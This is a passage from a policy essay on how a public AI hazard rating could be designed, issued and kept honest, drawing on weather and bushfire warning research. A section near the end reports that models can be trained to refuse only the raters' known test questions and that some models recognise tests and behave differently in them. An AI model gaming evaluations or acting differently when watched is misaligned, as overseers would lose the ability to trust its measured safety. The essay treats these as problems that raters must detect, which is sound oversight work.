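Experiments with weather forecasts can separate the effects of different kinds of message. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. If they did not salt and the roads froze, they paid a large penalty. Everyone received a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt, and some also received the probability of freezing. Seeing the probability improved participants' decisions and made them more likely to follow good advice.

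Probabilities also help readers interpret words such as "likely". Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed statements from climate reports to readers in 24 countries and found that their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words.

Impact-based warnings describe what the weather will do, such as bring down trees and power lines, instead of giving only the wind speed. Potter and colleagues (2018) showed 1,364 New Zealanders warnings of a hypothetical storm. People who read the impact-based version felt more threatened and understood the effects better, but were not significantly more likely to say they would take precautions. However, in Casteel's (2016) study of American tornado warnings, participants playing the manager of a factory were more willing to send workers to shelter if the warning described the damage. The results may differ because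 Casteel's participants had an obvious action available.

None of these experiments compared a five-level scale with a probability, so they don't settle which is better for AI. Participants in the salting game also got feedback every night, which people using forecasts of a major AI attack would not. The results are more relevant to frequent harms, such as AI-assisted fraud, for which a rating service could publish both a level and a probability.

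### False alarms and a level that stays high

The half of Australians who misread the rating must have thought a day at "extreme" without a fire was a false alarm, although it wasn't. An AI rating would have the same problem if people took level 4 to mean that an attack was coming.

There is good evidence that real false alarms do harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in American areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms, although residents' impressions of the false-alarm rate did not match the actual rate. But LeClerc and Joslyn found that slightly reducing false alarms in the salting game made no significant difference, and that both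 very low and very high rates led to worse decisions. A forecaster who almost never gives a false alarm will probably miss some freezing nights.

People may also grow tired of correct warnings if acting on them is disruptive. CFA's *Fire Danger Ratings* advises Victorians to leave when the rating is "extreme" or higher. Suppose a town has eight such days each summer, and a fire reaches it on one in 200 of them. A household that always follows the advice will leave 200 times in 25 years, on average, to escape one fire. The advice may still be right, because that fire could kill them, but it is easy to understand why people wait until they see smoke. The Victorian inquiry heard about "leave early" burnout in seasons with several periods of high danger, but from only one submission.

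Experiencing a fire doesn't reliably make people more careful either. *Compressed fire seasons and changing risk* (Larin, 2026) describes 46 interviews about two fires in the same part of Victoria within ten months. The first fire made some residents more vigilant, while others felt safer because the land nearby had already burned.

People can keep trusting a hazard rating through many days without incident. In Jones's survey, residents gave the fire rating system an average of 7.7 out of 10 for trustworthiness. Trust in the fire service was the best predictor of trust in the rating, and people with no experience of fires relied on it most. Residents can feel a hot wind and skiers can see cracks in the snow, but hardly anyone can see what an unreleased AI model can do, so most people's trust in an AI rating would depend on their trust in whoever issued it.

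Very little research covers hazard levels that stay high for months, and none of these studies followed the same people through such a period. In the Australian focus groups, the few people who deliberately ignored the signs often said that the arrow hadn't moved even though the weather had clearly changed. Ignoring a sign that seems broken is different from growing tired of a correct warning. The American terror alerts combined a constant level with vague advice, so we can't tell from them which did more damage.

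If an AI rating stayed at 4 for a year, the service would have to give people more than the number to follow, such as a monthly note on which conditions had changed. It should also avoid advice that people can keep up for only a few days.

### What can anyone do at level 4?

Probably the hardest objection to a public AI rating is that people can do little to protect themselves in response, and for households this is mostly right. A skier who sees an avalanche rating of 4 can stay home and be almost completely safe, but a household would still depend on the same bank, hospital and power grid as everyone else if the AI rating were 4.

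Some useful precautions, such as keeping an offline backup or agreeing on a family code word in case a caller imitates a relative's voice, take little money or effort and are worth taking at any level. A service that recommended them only at level 4 would leave people at level 3 unprotected for no reason. An action belongs to a level only if it is worth taking at that level but not at the one below.

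Organisations have more actions that fit this rule, as in the following sketch for a cyber rating.

| Audience | Worth doing at any level | Could start at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Households | Offline backups, strong logins, a family code word | Stop AI agents from spending money or sending email without approval |
| Hospitals and utilities | A tested plan for working without computers | Install urgent security fixes within two days, and close remote connections that staff can do without |
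| Software maintainers | Secure accounts, a list of all outside code in use | Have a second person approve every release, and put security fixes before new features |
| Regulators | Collect incident reports | Require new safeguard tests, and pay for emergency help for small hospitals |
| AI companies | Monitor for misuse, protect models from theft | Restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted customers |

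Hospitals and utilities would have to separate measures they can sustain from measures they can't. If an extra night shift of security staff costs $3,000, two weeks of it cost $42,000 and a year costs about $1.1 million. A hospital could reasonably pay for the two weeks after a specific warning, but not for a year because of a general level. Faster security fixes are easier to keep up, and they become more valuable the longer the level stays high. (A hospital still has to test fixes on medical equipment, so two days may be too short for some machines.)

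Software maintainers look after code that others build on, and many are volunteers. A high cyber level matters to them because a model that can break into a hardened network can probably also find flaws in their code. But a volunteer with two free evenings a week can't do much more when the level rises. Level 4 would be most useful to them if it also triggered funding or early access to AI tools that find flaws.

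Unlike skiers, who can't make the snow more stable, regulators and AI companies can change the hazard itself. A company can restrict a model the same day. In the worked cyber example, restricting GPT-6.2 Astra to vetted customers lowered the level from 4 to 3. So at level 4, the most effective actions are ones that only a few companies and the authorities that supervise them can take. Because those actions fall to them, the companies also have a strong reason to dispute the level.

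A public rating can still be useful to citizens. If regulators and hospitals had published what they would do at level 4, patients could ask whether their local hospital had done it, and voters could ask the same about the government. Without such commitments, households would learn that conditions were dangerous but could do little in response.

### When people are already worried

Many people are already worried about AI. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). AP-NORC found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

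These figures weaken the case for a rating whose main purpose is to alert people to danger. They don't show that people know which dangers are most pressing or how to reduce them. Someone can be very concerned about human survival and still let an AI agent pay bills unsupervised.

A message informs a choice if a different message would have led people to choose differently. Suppose a hospital's managers have money for either better network security or more protective equipment for staff. If cyber is at level 4 and biology at level 2, they have a reason to start with the network. If the levels were reversed, they would have a reason to start with the equipment. Hearing only that "AI danger is high" would not help them choose, and might make them more anxious. The New Zealand storm experiment shows that a message can raise concern without changing what people plan to do.

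A worried public may learn the most from a low or falling rating. If better safeguards brought the cyber rating down from 4 to 3, people would learn that the danger can be reduced and who had reduced it. But a rating describes present conditions, while the Quinnipiac question was about future AI. A reader who took a 2 for loss of control to mean that the next generation of models would be safe would be badly misled. Others might take a 4 for cyberattacks as a sign that extinction was near. Both mistakes are as easy to make as the one about the fire signs, so the field and period each rating covers would have to appear next to the number.

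### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI hazard rating on the public. Giving people made-up ratings of real AI hazards would be dishonest, but an experiment could avoid this by using a game like the one with the icy roads.

Each participant would run an imaginary clinic for 24 months and receive a small cash payment for any points left at the end. Every month, the participant could spend 10 points to secure the clinic's network. An AI-assisted attack on an unsecured network would take away 100 points, so securing it would save points on average whenever the chance of an attack was above 10%. The researchers would set the chance at 5% in months at level 3 and 20% in months at level 4, so the best policy would be to secure the network only at level 4.

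Participants would be randomly assigned to one of five groups:

- a level with no explanation
- a level with a description and advice
- a probability
- a level and a probability together
- general news about the dangers of AI, with no level or probability

The main result would be the share of people who paid at level 4 minus the share who paid at level 3. The message would have informed their choice if 80% paid at level 4 and 30% at level 3, but only alarmed them if 80% paid at both. The researchers would also ask people how worried they felt, whether level 4 meant an attack was likely, and whether it was twice as bad as level 2.

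To test for fatigue, half of each group would get their 12 level-4 months in a row, and the other half would get them scattered through the two years. Both halves would suffer the same number of attacks. If people in the first half gradually stopped paying, the constant level would have weakened their response even though the level was accurate.

The experiment would not have to be very large. If good advice raised the share who paid at level 4 from 60% to 70%, about 350 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the avalanche survey, 29% of people dropped out before the end, so to allow for similar losses the researchers would need to recruit about 500 people per group, or 2,500 in all. Comparing the two halves of each group would require more.

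The game would still be an easier test of ratings than real life, because its levels correspond to known chances of attack. Once a real rating existed, a second trial could give the true level to a group of real hospitals and also give a random half of them a list of tasks for that level. The researchers could measure how many days each hospital took to install urgent security fixes, which would be better evidence than asking its managers what they intended to do.

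## Who could issue an AI hazard rating, and what would keep it honest?

Most people would have to take an AI hazard rating on trust, so it matters who issues it. A good issuer would have access to unreleased models, independence from companies and politicians with a stake in the rating, enough skilled staff to keep testing, and credibility in more than one country. No existing organisation has all of these.

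### The candidates

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Capacity | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Good, if companies agree | From companies, less so from ministers | Three years of testing, its own simulated networks | Mainly Britain and its allies |
| US federal agencies | Potentially the best | Weakened by the aim of keeping America ahead | Weapons laboratories and spy agencies, but few finished AI tests | Strong at home, weak in China |
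| International AI Safety Report's panel | Mostly published research | Members from many countries | More than 100 experts, no laboratory | The widest |
| A non-profit monitor | Released models, others by invitation | Depends on who pays | Small staff | Depends on the press |
| The AI companies | Complete, for their own models | None | The largest | Mainly customers and investors |

The UK institute has the best record of testing, but it has no legal right to see a model, so a company that disliked its level could refuse the next test. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists the missing right of access as a gap in British regulation, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and mandatory incident reporting. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*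 (2026) says the institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers and hopes to work out good practice with them. That is a sensible way to keep companies cooperating, but it would make giving one of them a 5 awkward.

The US government has more leverage, because most of the leading developers are American. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it in effect already approves advanced models before release. This could make it a poor judge of the danger afterwards, because raising the hazard level over a model it had approved would mean criticising its own decision. The government also wants the industry to succeed. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs a White House body on advanced AI called the SI Force. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a statement in which he calls cooperation with the companies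 essential to America's "commercial leadership" as well as its security.

The International AI Safety Report has an advisory panel with members from about 30 countries, so no single government could easily dictate its conclusions. But the report reviews other people's research, and the full version comes out only about once a year. Issuing a monthly hazard level would require a permanent staff and test results from other organizations.

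A non-profit could start soonest. The tests can be cheap to run. For example, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against the UK institute's hardest network would cost about $2,000 at the median price. Building such a network is much harder, and so is getting access to unreleased models. METR has assessed agents inside four companies, but only because the companies gave it permission.

AI companies know the most about their models, but they also have an obvious conflict of interest, more so than any other candidate, and none could credibly rate a rival. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours stronger public institutions that test models before release and support independent assessments.

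Outside auditors could supply some of the missing access. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But a developer that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to grade mortgage securities. Many of those securities got top grades and later collapsed. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the rating service to assign the auditors.

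Splitting the work among several bodies is probably better than giving it all to one. A government institute with a legal right of access could run the tests, and a panel of outside experts with fixed terms could set the rating without a minister's approval. A non-profit could publish a second rating based only on public evidence. If the two ratings often differed, the panel would have to explain why.

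### The US proposal for hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the November 2026 proposal for common hazard levels, would make several federal agencies jointly responsible for issuing ratings. They include the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The document names no author or sponsor.

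Two existing systems are models for an AI hazard rating. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the serious effects of an accident could reach: close to the material (category 3), elsewhere on the site (category 2), or beyond its boundary (category 1). The category depends largely on how much radioactive material the facility holds. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines biosafety levels for laboratory work. Work with the Ebola virus requires level 4, where staff may wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

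Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and physicists know what a given amount can do, but AI testers have no equivalent. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of an earlier OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, points out that the blueprint relies on things that don't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to develop.

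The same objection applies to the November proposal, which gives the agencies six months to publish the levels and a plan for putting them into practice. The deadline seems feasible for cyberattacks, where good tests already exist. For loss of control, the agencies would probably have to publish provisional levels and revise them. The proposal also calls for testing the levels against real incidents, which could expose gaps early. For example, a draft that covered only products for sale would not have required strict containment for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

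Federal examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. They would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions. For military AI, contractors would have to disclose known risks and significant incidents, and companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

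The examiners may be the most valuable part for a public rating. An examiner with full access could have a team measure how long GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards hold, the number missing from the worked cyber example. But examiners could become too friendly with a company after years in its offices, so they should rotate.

Three bills in Congress overlap with the proposal. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for checks. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills includes a danger level for the public. Senator Maria Cantwell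 has published six principles for AI legislation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she wants the federal government to have a role in testing.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time, and about 2.4-fold in the six months that the November proposal allows. Levels based on the best model of the day could be out of date before they became law, so the agencies would need a quick way to add new ones.

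### Levels that bind and levels that inform

The proposed hazard levels would determine what protection developers must give a model, while an avalanche level is only meant to inform the public. A single number can't work well both as a requirement for developers and as information for the public.

The main reason to separate a public level from a binding one is that a binding level, which determines the safeguards a company must have, has to ignore those already in place. If good safeguards lowered a model's binding level, the company could remove some of them, which would raise the level again. A public level should reflect the danger that remains after safeguards are applied, so it has to count them.

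In the worked cyber example, the requirement would be 100 hours whether the safeguards held for 30 hours or 150, but the public level would be 4 at 30 hours and 3 at 150.

The two kinds of level also need different standards of proof. A company that loses sales because of a binding level will want to see the evidence and appeal, and a court may take months to decide. A public rating has to reflect the best judgement available this week, even if it might be wrong. If a public rating of 4 automatically took a product off the market, the raters would have to write for the company's lawyers. They could also expect the kind of pressure that the people who draw the drought map get from ranchers whose aid depends on its levels.

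The regulator should therefore base its orders on what a model can do, and the public level should carry advice but no legal force. Companies could ignore such a level more easily. But raters could raise it quickly, and hospitals could still commit in advance to what they would do at level 4.

### Evidence that nobody can publish

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

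The public had already received several days of confusing warnings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised the operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. It described the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, as "a significant threat". *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that on the same day, the NSA and two other US cyber offices stated that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues write that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was. Bitcoin fell sharply, and an unnamed US official said that people didn't have to hoard food.

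Both official statements can be true, because some secrets have to last a long time. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this situation. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to switch > years until attackers can read it

Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch, its patient records must stay secret for 20 years after that, and attackers will be able to read them in ten. Since three plus 20 is more than ten, the hospital should start now, even though attackers can't read the records today. A shop that needs one year to switch and must keep its messages secret for only a week has much more time.

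A hazard rating with a stated period could have made this clearer. The service could have left the cyber level for December unchanged and issued separate advice to switch within a few years. If it had had evidence that criminals could already use the weaknesses, it would have raised the level. The official warnings mixed the two timescales, and readers had no common scale for comparing them.

Readers would still have to trust the service about the secret evidence, but the non-profit's second rating, based on public evidence, would help. If the official level were 4 and the non-profit's were 3, people would know that the official level might rest partly on evidence they couldn't see.

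Even that difference could help an attacker. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who worked out a likely explanation within about a day of the NSA's notice. He reasoned that the discovery came from AI companies, and he saw that the notice mentioned no big advance in building quantum computers. This suggested an attack that runs on ordinary computers, probably against widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Nobody has publicly confirmed this, but it shows how much an expert can infer from a carefully worded warning. A bare number would reveal less, but it would also be less useful to defenders, who need to know which systems to replace even though attackers can use the same information to choose targets.

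A few outside experts with security clearance could read the secret file and say publicly whether it justified the level. Britain's cyber agency did something like this when it confirmed that the discovery was real. But a close ally is not very independent, and an AI rating would need reviewers who were free to disagree.

The service could also make its secret evidence checkable later. It would put the evidence in a file, add a long random string so that nobody could guess the contents, and run the file through a hash function. This produces a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The service would publish the fingerprint with the level, and the file itself once the danger had passed. Anyone could then confirm that it was the original file. This would stop the raters from inventing better reasons afterwards, though it can't show that they interpreted the evidence correctly.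 In the cryptography case, it could eventually show how long the companies and the government waited before warning the public.

### Companies that want a different level

A company can train a model to refuse the exact questions raters use, without making the model much safer. Raters can detect this by asking new questions. If a model refuses 95% of last year's questions but only 75% of equally difficult new ones, the raters should base its rating on the 75%.

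This limits how much of the method the service can publish. It should publish its rules, its cut-offs and any questions it no longer uses, but keep the current questions secret. Outsiders could then check how the raters turned scores into levels, but could check the latest scores only after some delay. Publishing the method is still the most important safeguard, because without it nobody can tell an honest change of level from a political one.

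Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them, so raters need evidence from ordinary use as well.

A developer that sells to hospitals wants a low hazard rating, but one that is raising money or selling cyber defence may want a high rating to make its model seem as powerful as possible. So raters can't correct for company influence by always assuming that the true danger is higher. They should choose and run the tests themselves. A company could see the draft to correct mistakes, provided that the rating service published every correction the company asked for and whether the raters accepted it. Concordia AI's agreement with DeepSeek, which fixed the fee in advance and ruled out a veto, is a useful precedent.

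Influence over the rules is harder to prevent. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained. The bill would let the government block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a limit may be reasonable, but its effect depends heavily on how it counts damage. In Anterola and colleagues' ransomware example, the extra attacks cost $12 billion a year in total but only $4 million each. If the limit applied to single incidents, a model that caused all this damage could stay on the market.

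Companies know a lot about their own models, so they should be able to argue about such rules, but only in public. The service should announce any change months before it takes effect. For a while, it should also publish the level under both the old and new rules, so that readers can see whether the danger has fallen or only the definition has changed.

### Governments that fear alarm

Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. That was sensible for a flaw that criminals might exploit, but it would be dangerous for a regular rating. Governments have good reasons to avoid a panic, and officials could delay a rating of 4 until after an election or a trade summit.

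Fixed dates would make this harder. If the level came out at 8:30 on the first Thursday of every month, everyone would notice if it didn't appear. Nobody would have an excuse to show it to favoured investors first, which matters because the December warnings moved markets. The service would also need the power to raise the level between dates in an emergency. But fixed dates protect only the timing, and an official could still pressure the raters to publish a 3 on schedule.

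Naming the authors gives them a reason to resist pressure, since their reputations depend on the rating, but it also tells lobbyists whom to call. A panel is harder to sway than a single author. Suppose seven named experts vote and the median becomes the level. If five vote for 4 and two for 3, an official who wanted a 3 would have to change two votes, instead of persuading the one expert who decided alone.

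The panel should publish the number of votes for each level and let the minority explain its view. Readers would know whether a 4 was nearly a 3, and a sudden shift in the votes without new evidence would look suspicious. The service could keep individual votes secret for a year or so to protect members from harassment. But a company could quote the minority whenever it disliked the level, and a panel that always split four to three would inspire little confidence.

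Fear of blame can also keep a level too high, as it may have done with the American terror alerts. A written rule for lowering the level would give officials some protection from blame. For example, the service could lower it only after improved safeguards had passed two monthly tests in a row.

Suppose bad safeguards pass a test by luck 20% of the time, and good ones pass 90% of the time. If the service required only one pass, it would wrongly lower the level after 20% of tests of bad safeguards. If it required two passes in a row and the tests were independent, two tests of bad safeguards would wrongly lower the level only 4% of the time. But with monthly tests, good safeguards would take about 2.3 months on average to pass twice in a row, compared with 1.1 months to pass once, so the public would see a level that was too high for about five extra weeks.

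That drawback seems acceptable when a mistake could leave hospitals unprepared. But the two tests are not independent if they share a flaw, such as omitting the same type of jailbreak. A different team should therefore run the second test with its own methods.
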